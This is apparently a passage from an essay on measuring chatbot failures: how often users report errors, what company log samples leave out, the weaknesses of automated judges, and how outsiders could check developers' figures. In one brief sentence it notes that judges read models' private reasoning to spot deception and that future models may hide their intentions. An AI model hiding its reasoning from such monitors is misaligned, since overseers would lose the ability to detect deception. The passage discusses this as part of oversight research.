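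These rates are much higher than a company should expect from its feedback button, because the participants knew they were in a study and only had to tell the chatbot what to change. Factual errors are probably harder to notice, too. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most people using a chatbot to study science and technical subjects struggled to detect its factual errors, even with reading materials and the internet available.

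A more realistic study would recruit ordinary users, tell them that some answers over the next few months would contain harmless errors, and leave the normal feedback button as the only way to report them. The errors should be infrequent, because frequent errors might lead people to stop using the chatbot, and then they couldn't report its mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams, and people who saw more errors used it less.

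If participants reported 20 of 2,000 planted errors, the reporting rate would be about 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.5%. Using the lower figure, a developer with ten million conversations and no reports could conclude that similar errors occur in at most about 1 conversation in 20,000. If participants reported none of the 2,000, the study would put the reporting rate below about 1 in 670 but set no minimum, so the developer could not conclude anything from the absence of reports.

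Researchers can't ethically plant a dangerous drug dose in a parent's chat, so they need another way to measure how often users report the most serious errors. A developer can check how many users clicked thumbs-down on the failures that reviewers confirmed in a random sample. If 5 out of 1,000 did, the reporting rate through that button is 1 in 200. This requires no deception and measures how people behave when they don't know they are being studied. The estimated rate will still be too high if the reviewers, like the users, miss the subtlest failures.

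### What the logs leave out

A random sample represents only the conversations that a company can search. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. They had good privacy or technical reasons for these exclusions, but the missing conversations may differ from the rest. For example, a person asking about an affair or an arrest is probably more likely to choose a temporary chat. If a company can't search a fifth of its conversations, and a problem occurs in 5 of every 1,000 of those but 1 of every 1,000 of the rest, the true rate is 80% higher than the estimate from the sample.

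Williams and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation, so their method would also miss dependence that builds gradually. Detecting that dependence would require linking one person's conversations over months, which invades privacy much more than reading a single anonymous exchange.

Judges may also make the same mistakes as the model. If a chatbot gives a false filing deadline because many websites repeat it, a judge trained on the same websites will probably mark the answer correct. Agreement from a second judge with similar training adds little evidence. Human labellers can catch the mistake only if they know the law. Some of OpenAI's judges also read the model's private reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

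### Whether outsiders should have access

Outsiders without access to the logs need substitutes. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the public WildChat conversations, which are two to three years old. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. For the three most recent models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The estimates were far less accurate for problems involving tool use or long tasks, because WildChat contains little of either.

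The same method can compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four developers, and they acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out bias toward OpenAI's models.

The case for giving outsiders access is that a company now chooses the sample, writes the definitions, runs the judge and decides what to publish, even though it has an interest in low numbers. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Independent researchers could also apply the same definition to several companies and might look for problems that a developer had not considered.

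The case against reading these conversations is that they are often very private. Removing a user's name does not make an account of a divorce anonymous, and the spouse never agreed to let anyone read it. Every additional reader or copy increases the risk of a leak. If people expected strangers to read their chats, more of them would opt out or stop discussing private matters, and the remaining sample would be less representative.

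Most of these objections apply to handing over the logs, which isn't necessary for checking the company's figures. Outsiders could write the definitions and draw the random sample on the company's own systems, then take away only the totals. A few vetted specialists, bound by confidentiality, could read enough conversations on site to measure the judge's errors. They would also need to see what the company had excluded, since even a random sample would be misleading if it were drawn from the wrong set of conversations. This would still expose some private conversations to a few more people, but it would let someone other than the developer vouch for the numbers.

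Public datasets are also useful, particularly for researchers who have no agreement with a company. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers help build newer ones with data from users who consent, and check them against private data.

### Asking for better reports

Better reporting channels can reveal some problems that searches miss, especially harm that happens after the chat or to someone other than the user. Wei and Heim point out that not every developer has a channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always record what harm occurred. A thumbs-down rating gives even less detail about the harm than these forms do.

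Specific questions may help people who have only a vague suspicion. A form could ask whether any fact turned out to be wrong, whether the user acted on it, and what happened next. Some evidence suggests that directing people's attention helps them find errors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which participants checking AI-written text found 17% of the omissions without help, and 48% or 54% when the text contained highlighting. The more extensive highlighting made the experiment's two tasks take 43% and 61% longer, so users would probably tolerate such help only where mistakes are serious.

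Forms should also invite reports from people who caught an error in time. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A father who notices a wrong dose before giving it to his daughter has found a fault that could have injured her, but a form that asks only about injuries would exclude his report.

Where people report a problem also affects whether the developer learns of it. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Many people use AI models inside another company's product, such as a bank's help page, and will complain to that company. The model's developer will never see these complaints unless the company passes them on.

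Promising confidentiality may bring in reports that people would otherwise be too afraid to make. The US system for voluntary aviation reports has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs it and removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Both systems depend mainly on employees, who fear for their jobs, but a lawyer who relied on a case invented by an AI model has a similar reason to keep quiet.

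Relatives and other third parties need a way to report problems that doesn't require an account or a transcript. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified the most new incidents, but patients and their families also identified some. A man's sister may notice that he has stopped sleeping and talks only about his discoveries with a chatbot, long before he would call this a problem. Some such reports would be malicious or mistaken, and the company could not tell her whether he has an account, but it could record what she observed and advise her on getting him help. If she gave enough detail to identify his account, trained staff could decide whether the risk to him justified reading his conversations.
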